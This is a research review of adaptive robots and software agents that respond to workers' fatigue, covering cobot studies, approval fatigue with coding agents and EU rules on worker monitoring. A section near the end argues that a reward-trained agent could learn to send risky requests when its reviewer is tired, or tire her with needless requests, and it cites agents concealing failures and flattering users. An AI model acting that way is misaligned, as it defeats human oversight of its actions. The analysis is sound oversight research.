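The average NASA-TLX score was 9.65 with the fixed robot and 8.36 with the adaptive one, a drop of 1.29 points, or about 13 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.31 to 2.27, so the benefit could be very small or almost twice as large as the estimate. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred the adaptive robot. One recalled that the fixed robot "was fast even though I was working there".

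The pupil measurements are weaker evidence. The abstract reports a reduction in physiologically measured load, but overall pupil size did not differ significantly between the two versions. The clearest differences appeared while people were first trying out the robot and in the two seconds after they came within about 20 centimeters of it. People's NASA-TLX scores also did not predict their pupil size.

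The larger problem is that the adaptive arm ran on average at 67 per cent of the fixed arm's speed, and at full speed for only 29 per cent of the time. An arm running at a steady 67 per cent might have reduced workload just as much without a camera. It would probably also have been quieter than the fixed arm, which three participants described as louder and more frightening. There is a good argument that the adaptive arm would still do better, because it was slowest when people were closest, which is when a fast arm is most threatening. To find out, researchers would need to test a third version with the same average speed and no adaptation.

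Participants' expectations may also have helped. The researchers explained the adaptive features beforehand and let people try them, because participants in a pilot study had felt overloaded and missed the changes. Even so, five of the 16 said they had not consciously noticed any adaptation while building.

### PRO-MIND

Lagomarsino and colleagues, at the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa, used signals from a person's body to control the robot. Their system, PRO-MIND, has 15 versions of each movement, ordered from the smoothest and slowest to the fastest and jerkiest, and starts with the eighth. A chest strap records the person's heartbeat. Every 30 seconds, the software calculates the average time between beats and compares it with earlier values and with the person's resting level. If the average falls by more than 0.02 seconds, the robot switches to a slower version, and if the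 person relaxes, it switches to a faster one. The robot can also switch to a slower version when a camera detects frantic movements.

For a heart beating 75 times a minute, the threshold of 0.02 seconds amounts to a rise of only about two beats a minute, which a few extra steps could cause. The system also keeps the arm farther away when the camera images suggest that the person is distracted or making more mental effort.

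In the main experiment, 24 students and research staff worked with a robot to sort objects for recycling. Each box contained objects with codes, and a screen showed which objects to hand to the robot, which sorted them by material. Everyone did ten boxes with each of three robots, in random order: one that always made the fastest movements, one that always made the smoothest, and the adaptive one.

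| | Fastest | Smoothest | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes per minute | 2.17 | 0.47 | 1.64 |
| Time for ten boxes, approximately | 4.6 minutes | 21 minutes | 6.1 minutes |
| Errors per box | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Error-free boxes per minute, if no box has two errors | 1.58 | 0.46 | 1.61 |

The adaptive robot got through 24 per cent fewer boxes than the fastest one, but people made far more errors with the fastest robot, either choosing a wrong object or failing to hand one over in time. If each error spoils a different box, the two robots produce about the same number of good boxes. Whether a factory would gain from the adaptive robot therefore depends on how much it costs to correct an error.

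Participants' heartbeats indicated more stress with the fastest robot than with the other two, and their NASA-TLX workload scores were also highest with it. On both measures, the adaptive robot did about as well as the smoothest one, and participants found it less frustrating. More than half of them called the smoothest robot unnecessarily slow, and a similar share called the fastest one too fast. Only four complained about the adaptive robot's speed.

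These results are better than the St. Gallen ones in one respect, because the experiment included a slow robot as well as a fast one. But both fixed robots were extremes, and few factories would accept the slow one's 21 minutes for ten boxes. A robot that stayed on the eighth version, where the adaptive robot began, would also have avoided both extremes. The adaptive robot was also the only one that changed its path, so people may have liked it for keeping its distance. Eight participants said the arm came too close in the fixed versions. The experiment can't separate the benefits of a medium speed, a better path and a response to stress.

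*A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* (2025) describes the experiment that comes closest to making that separation. The experiment compared a robot that adjusted its speed to the worker's stress and pace with one that matched only the worker's pace and one that did not adjust. The first kept productivity good and caused less stress than the other two. This suggests that measuring stress has some benefit beyond matching pace, which needs no body sensor. But a robot that slows down for stress probably also runs more slowly on average, which might explain the lower stress unless the researchers equalized the speeds. A yoked control would also test whether the timing matters.

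### An adjustment that nobody experienced

Korivand, Galvani and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Human–Robot Teaming Performance through Q-Learning-Based Task Load Adjustment*, report that they predicted performance with 95.45 per cent accuracy and improved it by adjusting the robot's speed. In their experiment at the University of Alabama, 22 students used a caliper to measure eight dimensions on three machine parts that a robot brought them. They did this once with the robot at its normal speed and once with it slowing to a third of that speed whenever it detected them within its reach. A wristband on each arm recorded movement, pulse, sweat and skin temperature.

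The program used the wristband data to sort sessions into three groups, which the researchers call accurate, inaccurate through disengagement and inaccurate through stress. But the groups depend on whether the person's NASA-TLX score was below 33, from 33 to 66, or above 66. The researchers weighted the six scales so that the scores of the people who measured most accurately fell mainly in the middle group. The 95.45 per cent is therefore how often the program identified the right band of a questionnaire score. When the researchers weighted the six scales equally, their best program reached only 64.77 per cent.

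The test may also have been easier than it looks. The published percentages fit a total of 88 recordings, which would mean 22 people recorded on both wrists in two sessions. If the researchers divided these at random, the program could have been trained on a recording from someone's left wrist and tested on one from their right wrist in the same session. Its score would then be a poor guide to how well it would do with a new worker.

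No participant worked with a robot that changed its speed in response to these predictions, because the wristbands could deliver their data only after the recording had finished. Instead, the researchers recalculated the questionnaire answers, multiplying each rating of time pressure by a factor that represented a faster or slower robot. For the other five scales, they multiplied each rating by the same factor and by that scale's correlation with time pressure. In this calculation, 25 of 29 scores moved into the middle band.

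The calculation is unsound because a correlation doesn't measure how much one rating changes when another does. The correlation for mental demand was 0.67, so the formula cuts mental demand by a third even when the robot's speed stays the same and the factor is 1. This can lower a person's estimated workload.

The students did work with a robot that slowed down near them. With it, the task took an average of 3 minutes 54 seconds instead of 2 minutes 59, or 31 per cent longer. The researchers used the two speeds to collect varied data and did not compare how hard people found them. One part of their proposal that does deserve a trial is having the system recommend a rest break if slowing the robot is not enough. Most of the adaptive designs leave this out.

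### Robots that take over from tired muscles

Ergonomists usually assess physical strain by watching people work and filling in worksheets. As Lorenzini, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2023) explain in *Ergonomic human-robot collaboration in industry*, this takes time and gives no immediate result, so a robot needs another method to respond during the work. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes two. In one, cameras or other sensors track the person's movements, and software estimates how much energy they have used. When the estimate passes a safe limit, the robot takes over some tasks until the person recovers. In the other, sensors on the shoulder measure the electrical activity of the muscles. The robot at first follows the person's movements, then gradually takes on more of the effort as the muscles tire.

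These designs have two advantages over slowing down. The robot does more of the work, so output need not fall. The person is also less likely to get the heavy work back too soon, because the estimate of their accumulated fatigue falls only as they rest. However, a tired person may end up watching a robot, which can be dull and tiring.

In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025), people felt safest with a robot that moved only under their control, but found it more physically tiring than one that worked out their intentions and acted on them.

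Software for detecting general tiredness is now freely available. Goonetilleke and Khalid (2026), in *Predictive fatigue-aware human-robot collaboration*, published a system that runs on an ordinary laptop and a standard robot arm. It combines four signs, each scored from 0 to 1, into one fatigue score:

fatigue = 0.30 × blink rate + 0.25 × blink length + 0.30 × share of time with eyes mostly closed + 0.15 × jerkiness of the hand.

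| Fatigue score | What the robot does when it fetches objects |
|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | Moves at full speed |
| 0.30 to 0.59 | Takes 1.5 times as long over each movement |
| 0.60 to 0.79 | Takes 2.5 times as long, and releases an object only after the person confirms twice |
| 0.80 and above | Refuses new commands until the score drops |

If dry air makes a worker blink 28 times a minute, blink rate gets its maximum score and contributes 0.30, so the robot slows down even if every other sign is normal. Goonetilleke and Khalid calculated that modest changes to the weights would move only 3 to 6 per cent of possible readings into another band, so the bands are stable. The calculation doesn't show that the bands correspond to real tiredness, and the researchers have not yet calibrated them for individual workers.

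No one has shown that the system detects fatigue, either. One operator tested it, and the eye-tracking glasses were faulty that day and kept sending data after the operator took them off. The researchers therefore fed simulated fatigue signals to the robot, which responded as designed. The 99.62 per cent accuracy they report is for recognizing hand gestures. They describe the work as a feasibility study and plan to test the system with working glasses on more people.

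### What happens to output

Hostettler and colleagues estimate that their adaptive robot could reduce productivity by about 33 per cent. That figure is the difference in average speed, since a buffer in the experiment kept the handovers at 35 seconds in both versions. In a factory, the loss would depend on whether the worker has to wait for the robot. Suppose a worker needs 30 seconds to build a part while the robot is away, and the robot's trip takes 20 seconds. Slowing the robot by a third lengthens the trip to 30 seconds, so the worker still doesn't wait and output stays the same. If the trip already takes 30 seconds, the same slowdown lengthens it to 45, and output falls by a third.

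A robot can sometimes keep its distance from people without slowing down. In another experiment, Lagomarsino and colleagues had their arm steer around people while it stamped boxes. The task took 221.5 seconds on average, compared with 220.8 when nobody was in the way. They then used the participants' recorded movements to simulate an arm that slows down near people, which took 283.5 seconds, or 28 per cent longer. Real people might have moved differently beside that arm, but the comparison suggests that slowing down to make people feel safe adds a lot of time to the task.

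*Dynamic velocity scaling for industrial collaborative robots* (Manzardo, Fraboni and colleagues, 2026) reports the one clear gain in output. In a test with 26 participants, a robot that adjusted its speed to the operator's workload and gaze raised productivity by 18 per cent and improved workload by 5 per cent. This may be partly because a robot that can tell when someone is watching it may not need to be as cautious as one that can only measure distance. If so, the main benefit of sensing is that the robot can go faster, and an employer might buy it for that reason whether or not it makes anyone's work easier.

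Output matters to workers too. Three of the 15 people who preferred the St. Gallen robot said they would probably choose the fixed-speed one if they had a high performance target.

### A few minutes and a full shift

The St. Gallen participants built Lego models for 45 seconds with each robot, the Alabama students worked for three or four minutes at a time, and the Genoa participants worked for between about 5 and 21 minutes. All of these are much shorter than an eight-hour shift. Hostettler and colleagues dropped the idea of using blinks to detect fatigue partly because nobody became tired in such short sessions. Their participants' pupils also shrank within 5 to 10 minutes with both robots, which suggests that people were getting used to them. People may stop finding a robot threatening over a shift, in which case slowing it down would no longer help much.

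PRO-MIND compares a worker's heart rate with a resting level recorded just before work. Over a full eight-hour shift, heart rate could drift for reasons unrelated to stress, which might keep the robot slow. Workers would also learn how the system behaves. Anyone who wanted the St. Gallen robot's arm to slow down could stand closer to it. That would give workers some control, but it would also encourage them to stand near a moving machine.

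The participants differ from the workforce as well. Of the 1,031 people in the studies that Bassi and colleagues reviewed, 436 were students or researchers and only 61 were identified as workers. The occupations of the rest were not reported. Only two of the 46 studies took place in real workplaces, one at a food company and the other at manufacturing firms. Bassi and colleagues classify the first as a usability study and the second as a study of how operators' experience of robots changes over time, not as tests of adaptive speed. Their search ended in April 2024, but the newer experiments by Lopez and colleagues and by Goonetilleke and Khalid were not in working factories either.

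## What has been tried with software agents

Working with a software agent is tiring in a different way from working beside a robot, because the agent gives people things to read and judge, often faster than they can read them. Developers and researchers have mostly tried to ease this load by changing what agents ask and when they ask it. They have given much less attention to slowing agents down or running fewer of them.

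### Where the load comes from

Answering an approval request takes one click, but checking it can take several minutes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of an agent that asks to run a short setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. In 31 of the 290 reports, the request showed users a command without making clear what it would do to their files.

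Long outputs also take time to check. Mitchell and colleagues point out that to supervise an agent properly, a person has to follow its written reasoning, the tools it chooses and its changes of plan. She also has her own work to finish, which is why she was using the agent.

A person working with several agents has to remember what each one is doing. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, add that one agent's output often becomes another's input, so an early mistake spreads and becomes hard to trace. They also warn that too many plausible options can leave people unable to decide. Their paper reviews earlier research and does not measure how the load on the person grows with each extra agent.

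Agents can still reduce a person's total work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, which write and change software. Most said agents had lightened their workload, but many found supervising the agents mentally demanding.

### What people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the coding agent's requests for permission. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To measure approval fatigue more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, which replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the dangerous command only 13.6 per cent of the time.

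Testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The reviewer with three agents, who gets thirty requests an hour, would reach 50 requests in less than two hours. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also weren't protecting their own work, so they had less reason to read the requests.

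More worryingly, fresh testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. If that is typical, people would still approve most dangerous commands from an agent that adapted perfectly to their tiredness.

People also seem to look less closely as the months pass. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent between people's first and last reviews. The typical time from submission to review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

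Better code could explain the higher approval rate, since developers updated the agents during those months and Yu and colleagues did not measure quality directly. But approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, and reviewers whose approval rate rose tended to write fewer comments. The longer wait may reflect a backlog, which would give reviewers a reason to skim.

Developers who review code carefully don't always review an agent's requests carefully. In Wu's survey, 61 per cent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, possibly because the heaviest users see the most incidents and the most requests.

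### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who leave the work to an agent practice it less, so they get worse at recognizing mistakes, and their attention drifts while they wait for rare errors. They are then poorly prepared to step in when the agent fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

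Most of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who use AI, not people who have supervised agents for months. For example, they cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The approval figures show that people look less closely, but not that they have lost the ability to look closely. A reviewer who skims on Friday afternoon might catch every error on Monday morning. Rest or a slower pace could help with a lapse of attention, but recovering a lost skill would take practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both enforced breaks and regular work without AI.

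Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, which show that experienced users let the agent act without approval more often but also interrupted it more often. These users may have stopped checking each request so they could watch the overall direction of the work. That would be a sensible use of limited attention, though the records don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

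### Asking less, and asking better

Anthropic tries to reduce approval fatigue by removing most requests to the user. In auto mode, a separate program checks each action, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones. The agent goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In the test with planted commands, the program blocked 89 per cent of them, regardless of session length. Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the test, but even a much weaker program would have blocked more of them than the testers did.

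Auto mode doesn't adapt to anyone's state, yet it probably relieves people more than a well-timed request would. But they may use the time it frees to run more agents. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to. He goes back to reviewing each step when the work affects other teams.

Another idea is to let people decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 non-programmers. Each supervised a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided on each action individually. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting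 something.

The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but participants did not answer the remaining requests more carefully. The share of unwanted actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among participants without rules. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. They may have assumed the rules had already filtered out anything bad.

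Even so, the participants who approved every action individually blocked about 60 per cent of the unwanted ones, a far larger share than Anthropic's testers did. One likely reason is that seven of their 18 requests deserved a refusal, whereas the testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. This supports ranking requests by risk. If software filters out the harmless requests, a larger share of the rest will deserve a refusal, which gives people a reason to read them.

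In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) used a simulation to estimate how many requests a person should see. A language model scored 125 actions for risk, and a program sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a set number of requests, called its capacity. After that, its chance of catching one fell by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25, for example, the chance would be 50 per cent at the fiftieth request and 20 per cent from the sixty-fifth onwards.

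| Requests she can check reliably | Share of actions sent to her at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the simulated reviewer everything was worse in all three cases. But Turan assumed that the reviewer would tire in this way, so the result shows only what follows if people do. The reviewer also starts out perfect. If real reviewers catch only about one dangerous command in six when fresh, protecting their attention prevents fewer mistakes than it does in the simulation.

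People may pay more attention to requests when they are grouped than when they are filtered. Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests for permission. People seem to engage more with one large decision than with dozens of small ones, although rejecting a plan may only mean that they want something different. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent should finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. As with caps on requests, the danger is that people miss one bad step in a long bundle.

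Shorter outputs carry a similar risk, because a summary that is easy to skim can leave out the part that matters. One way around this is to make mistakes less harmful. For example, a reviewer can safely spend less time on a change that she can reverse later. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers mentioned firm limits on the agent, visible actions or actions that users could undo.

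None of these trials varied the agents' speed or the number running in parallel. The closest evidence still comes from the experiments with unmanned vehicles, in which less frequent prompts worked better.

### Waiting for a break in the task

Researchers have studied the timing of interruptions more thoroughly. For *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a commercial code editor an assistant that offered suggestions without being asked. Fifteen professional developers used it in their ordinary work for five days, and the researchers recorded 229 offers of help.

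Developers opened 52 per cent of the 155 offers the assistant made just after a commit, which saves a finished piece of work to the project's history. They opened 46 per cent of the 35 offers it made in response to an unclear instruction. When it stepped in after they had turned down an AI edit, they opened 31 per cent of 39 offers and dismissed 62 per cent. One participant said these offers felt "like advertisement".

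The results favor waiting for a natural break, but the offers differed in content as well as timing. After a commit, the assistant proposed a review of finished code, and after a rejected edit, it proposed more of what the developer had just refused. To isolate timing, the researchers would have had to make the same offer at different moments. Developers also may not have benefited from the offers they opened, and only 27 per cent of participants called the suggestions reliable.

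Kuo and colleagues also found that developers took 45.4 seconds on average to respond to a suggestion the assistant volunteered, compared with 101.4 seconds when they started the conversation themselves. They attribute the difference to better timing. Another possibility is that developers ask for help with their harder problems, which take longer to think about.

Codellaborator, the prototype in *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), offers help when a programmer is idle or moving between parts of a task. The system in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) holds back suggestions when a programmer is typing quickly or making many corrections or errors. Frequent errors could mean that the programmer is concentrating and should be left alone, or is stuck and needs help.

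An agent can easily delay optional suggestions, but one that needs approval may have to stop until it gets an answer. As with batched requests, the delay is tolerable if the agent has other work to do.

### Prototypes that sense the person's state

*AdaptAI* (Gadhvi, Petkar and colleagues, 2025) combines more sensors than most such systems. A wearable camera takes a picture every five seconds, software captures the computer screen, and a microphone picks up speech. A chest strap or smartwatch records the heartbeat, and a motion sensor counts steps. Language models turn these data into a log of what the person is doing. Every 15 minutes, the system can suggest a short break or some exercise, unless the person is in a meeting or doing something else that seems critical. It also drafts emails, and its chatbot becomes more encouraging when the person's heartbeat indicates stress.

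Fifteen professionals, with an average age of 25, did a math test, a typing test, a web-design task and a data-entry task, once with an ordinary chatbot and once with AdaptAI. The tasks took about 40 minutes in all. On a five-point scale, their average stress rating was 2.72 with AdaptAI, compared with 3.16 with the chatbot, and their average satisfaction with their performance was 3.85, compared with 3.28. They also rated the workload of each task on the six NASA-TLX scales, and ten of the 24 comparisons significantly favored AdaptAI.

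These gains may have little to do with sensing. The tasks were identical both times, and Gadhvi and colleagues do not describe varying the order, so participants may have found the work easier because they had done it before. AdaptAI also gave advice on the tasks, which could reduce the workload without any sensors. The published results are all questionnaire ratings, although the abstract mentions improved output. The system also classes anyone as highly stressed when fewer than 20 per cent of the gaps between their heartbeats differ from the previous gap by more than 50 milliseconds, however evenly their heart normally beats.

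*Wearable Meets LLM for Stress Management* (Neupane, Dongre and colleagues, 2025), a diary study, gives a better idea of how often a person wants a system to respond. Two of the researchers, both doctoral students, wore smartwatches for 22 days. When a watch detected a bodily change associated with stress, it prompted the wearer to describe what was happening. The wearer could then ask a chatbot for help.

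They logged 98 events and wanted help with 22. They rated 25 events as positive, such as celebrating an achievement, and 43 as negative, but wanted help with fewer than half of the negative ones. Rushing to catch a flight was stressful, for instance, but a chatbot could do nothing about it. The student who consulted the chatbot straight away used it 16 times, while the one who waited until the evening used it six times, perhaps because some problems had passed by then.

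An agent that reacted to every signal from the watch would therefore be unwelcome most of the time. But the study had two participants, both with an interest in the technology. Wanting advice is also different from wanting less work. Someone rushing for a flight would probably be glad if her software agents stopped sending requests. The chatbot itself was another source of load in the study. One student found that it produced long answers faster than anyone could read them, which made it hard to stay engaged.

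Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose estimating cognitive load from data the workplace already records instead of from body sensors. Their example is a submarine technician who has to check security alerts along with other duties. The vessel's systems already record how many other ships it is tracking and how often it changes course. In their design, more than 15 tracked ships, or three maneuvers in an hour, would count as high load, and the software would then hold back low-value alerts.

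The software would estimate the danger of an attack separately, so that a busy technician would still get the important alerts. It would also keep a record of everything it held back and occasionally make the technician review something it could have handled itself. Conklin and colleagues have not tested the design, and they say the thresholds need calibrating. But like the models from the drone experiment, the design could work from the reviewer's logs alone.

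### An agent that gains from a tired reviewer

Sensing creates a particular danger when the agent also learns. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their outputs, and companies often judge deployed agents by how rarely users disapprove. Suppose an agent gets one point for each request the reviewer approves and none for each she rejects. If she behaves like Anthropic's testers, a dangerous command gets 0.83 points on average early in a session and 0.95 after 50 requests. A harmless request that she always approves gets one point whenever the agent sends it.

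Training would then favor delaying the requests that an alert reviewer is most likely to reject. This could happen without anyone intending it, and without the agent having any concept of tiredness, as long as its timing varies and later requests are approved more often. The number of earlier requests is a crude guide to how tired the reviewer is, and a reading from her watch might be a better one. A well-designed system could use that reading to wait until after her break, but a badly rewarded agent could use it to ask just before.

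The agent could also gain by tiring its reviewer. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the program sent 88 per cent of the harmless actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40 per cent of the time with only 50 harmless actions. When it sent 26 per cent, the attack failed until there were about 100. An agent that earned more from requests made late in a session would have a similar reason to ask needless questions.

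This remains an argument, and researchers have not observed it in a working agent. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related potential loop, in which training on tired people's approvals teaches systems to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. They also suggest that an agent able to predict what a person won't inspect could choose its timing accordingly, but they report no case of it. Some of the conditions for such behavior have been observed. Testers approved more dangerous commands as requests piled up, and Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred models that flattered them and in which agents concealed their own failures.

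There are also reasons to expect a small effect. Waiting takes time, and developers usually reward agents for finishing quickly. Since users already approve 97 per cent of requests, better timing could raise the approval rate by three percentage points at most. But nearly all of that gain would come from the requests that most need an alert reader.

An agent can also make a simpler mistake without acting strategically. Some proposed systems would learn from a person's past approvals which approval requests to stop making. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and deadlines rather than what people want. If a reviewer approves twenty deletions at the end of a long day, the software could learn to stop asking her about deletions, and it would still not ask the next morning.

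Developers could reduce both risks by rewarding agents for actions that turn out to be right, whether or not a tired person approved them. They could also have a separate program decide when requests reach the reviewer, and hide its estimate of her state from the agent. That would not remove the incentive completely, because the agent could still count its own requests.

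## Can workers consent, and what may the data be used for?

An employer who records a reviewer's heartbeat to slow her software agents could also use the record to decide on bonuses or layoffs, even if the readings are hidden from the agents. The obvious safeguard is to ask her permission, but it is hard for her to refuse when she depends on the employer for her wages.

### Why a worker's agreement counts for little

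Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, consent is valid only if people give it freely and for a specific purpose, and they can withdraw it at any time. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, doubted that employees can refuse their employer without fearing or suffering a penalty. It concluded that employers should not rely on consent for most of the data they process. The Board makes an exception where refusing has no adverse consequences. For example, employees can validly agree to be filmed at their office if those who decline can work at similar desks elsewhere in the building.

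Regulators are stricter about health data, which employers may process only on a few grounds, such as explicit consent, duties under employment law or occupational medicine. In 2017 the Board's predecessor considered an employer who gives staff fitness trackers that record their heartbeat and sleep. It thought employees were highly unlikely to be able to give valid consent to the employer monitoring this data, and said that only the employee should have access to it.

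A manager who sees only a list of the workers who refused to wear a heart sensor can still learn something about their health. Suppose ten workers in a hundred have a heart condition, and half of them refuse because of it. If one in ten of the others also refuses, five of the 14 refusers, or 36 per cent, have a heart condition, compared with 10 per cent of all the workers.

The regulators' position is less paternalistic than it may seem. A night-shift driver with a sleep disorder might value an alarm far more than her privacy, and the GDPR doesn't stop her from buying a watch that warns her when she is tired. The difficulty begins when her employer supplies the watch and receives the readings.

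Discounting workers' consent doesn't necessarily give them more say, because employers can often rely on other legal grounds. In 2019 Greece's regulator fined PwC's Greek business €150,000, partly for asking staff to consent to data processing that rested on other grounds, which gave them the false impression that they had a choice. The most common alternative is the employer's "legitimate interests", which regulators and courts weigh against the worker's rights. Amazon relied on this ground in France.

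### Amazon's scanners in France

In December 2023, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French logistics company €32 million. The CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains that the warehouse scanners recorded every task, and that software used the records to measure each worker's quality, speed and inactivity. The CNIL considered three of these measures unlawful. The first flagged an error when a worker stored an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, the second flagged scanners idle for ten minutes or more, and the third covered interruptions of one to ten minutes. The CNIL objected that workers might have to justify even very short pauses.

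The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, disagreed with the CNIL about all three measures in December 2025. According to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin of national rulings, the court found that the measures did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required or intrude excessively on workers' privacy, health and safety. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* reports that the court saw the 1.25-second measure as a way to detect handling errors, not to impose a speed, and noted that the idle-time measure did not count short pauses. The court also understood the third measure more narrowly than the CNIL had, as covering only the moments around scheduled breaks.

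Amazon still lost on storage because it had kept all the measures for every worker for 31 days and could not show why each of its purposes needed them for so long. A picker who handles 200 items an hour, seven hours a day, would have 28,000 timed items on record after 20 days' work. The court reduced the fine to €15 million but upheld the decision on storage.

The ruling leaves an employer in France considerable room to time work without asking permission. It also favors systems that discard data after using them. The CNIL had pointed out that supervisors could use live data to see which workers were struggling and might need help, without a month of detailed history. A program that only chooses how long to wait before the next item needs even less data.

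### Emotion, stress and fatigue under the AI Act

EU law is stricter about inferring workers' emotions than about timing their work. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies even if a worker agrees. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains, the main reason for the ban is the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and students.

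*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, but defines such data broadly enough to include heartbeat, EEG, eye movements and the way someone types. It says the ban does not cover detecting fatigue or pain, which the Act's preamble classes as physical states. On this reading, software may detect a pilot's or driver's fatigue and suggest a break. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

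| What the software infers | From what | Position on the Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Blinking | Outside the ban |
| Stress or anxiety | Heartbeat, in an office | Banned |
| Stress or anxiety | Heartbeat, beside a dangerous machine | Allowed if strictly necessary |
| Boredom | EEG | Banned unless it creates a specific danger |
| Anger | Typing rhythm | Banned |
| Anger | The words typed | Outside the ban |
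| A backlog | Number of open requests | Outside the ban |
| Mental workload | Pupil size | Unclear |

Several of the prototypes would have legal problems under the ban. The robot that Goonetilleke and Khalid slowed down according to a worker's blinking would probably be lawful, because it aims to detect fatigue. PRO-MIND, which slows a robot when a person's heartbeat indicates stress, would need the safety exception, and it is not obvious that a small collaborative arm is dangerous enough to qualify. Mental workload is neither a typical emotion nor a physical state like pain. The Commission treats students' attention as covered by the ban, which suggests that some measures of workers' engagement could be covered too.

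Fatigue and emotion are easier to separate in law than in the body. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that pain and fatigue produce expressions that software can mistake for emotions. A manufacturer could also describe a stress detector as a fatigue detector, since both might respond to the same change in heart rate. The Commission says that companies can't avoid the ban by referring to attitudes instead of emotions, but a regulator would need to examine what a device detects to stop them from relabelling emotions as fatigue.

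The safety exception is narrow and doesn't cover general stress monitoring or the detection of burnout or depression. Employers must limit the sensing in time and scale, and consider whether something less intrusive would achieve the same purpose. An employer who wanted to monitor reviewers' heartbeats would therefore have to explain why an hourly break or a limit on open requests wouldn't be enough. The Commission also warns that continuous monitoring by wearable devices may itself increase stress.

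As the Commission reads the AI Act, employers may not use data collected under the exception for anything else, including judging performance. This explicit bar on reuse doesn't cover data from systems that detect only fatigue, because those systems don't need the exception. The GDPR still applies to that data.

The Act also classes AI as high-risk if it allocates tasks according to workers' behavior, or monitors and evaluates them. This brings requirements for testing, human oversight and informing workers. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties in an amendment that the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes. They now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, an explanation by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. An adaptive headset would probably count as high-risk even if a manager formally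 made the decisions, because the test in the Commission's draft guidelines is whether the system materially influences those decisions, as DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* reports.

A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### Couriers and drivers who work through apps

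The EU's Platform Work Directive gives stronger protection to people who get their work through apps, such as couriers and taxi drivers. Article 7 forbids platforms from using automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. Unlike the AI Act's ban, it has no safety exception and is not limited to biometric data, so it would also cover guesses about a courier's mood from the messages she types. Platforms also may not infer a worker's state of health. Another article forbids them from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers.

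The Directive could also block a system meant to protect workers. An app that estimated a courier's tiredness in order to send her fewer orders might break Article 7, depending on whether a court considered tiredness a psychological state or a matter of health. The app would avoid this problem if it instead stopped sending her orders after ten hours of work.

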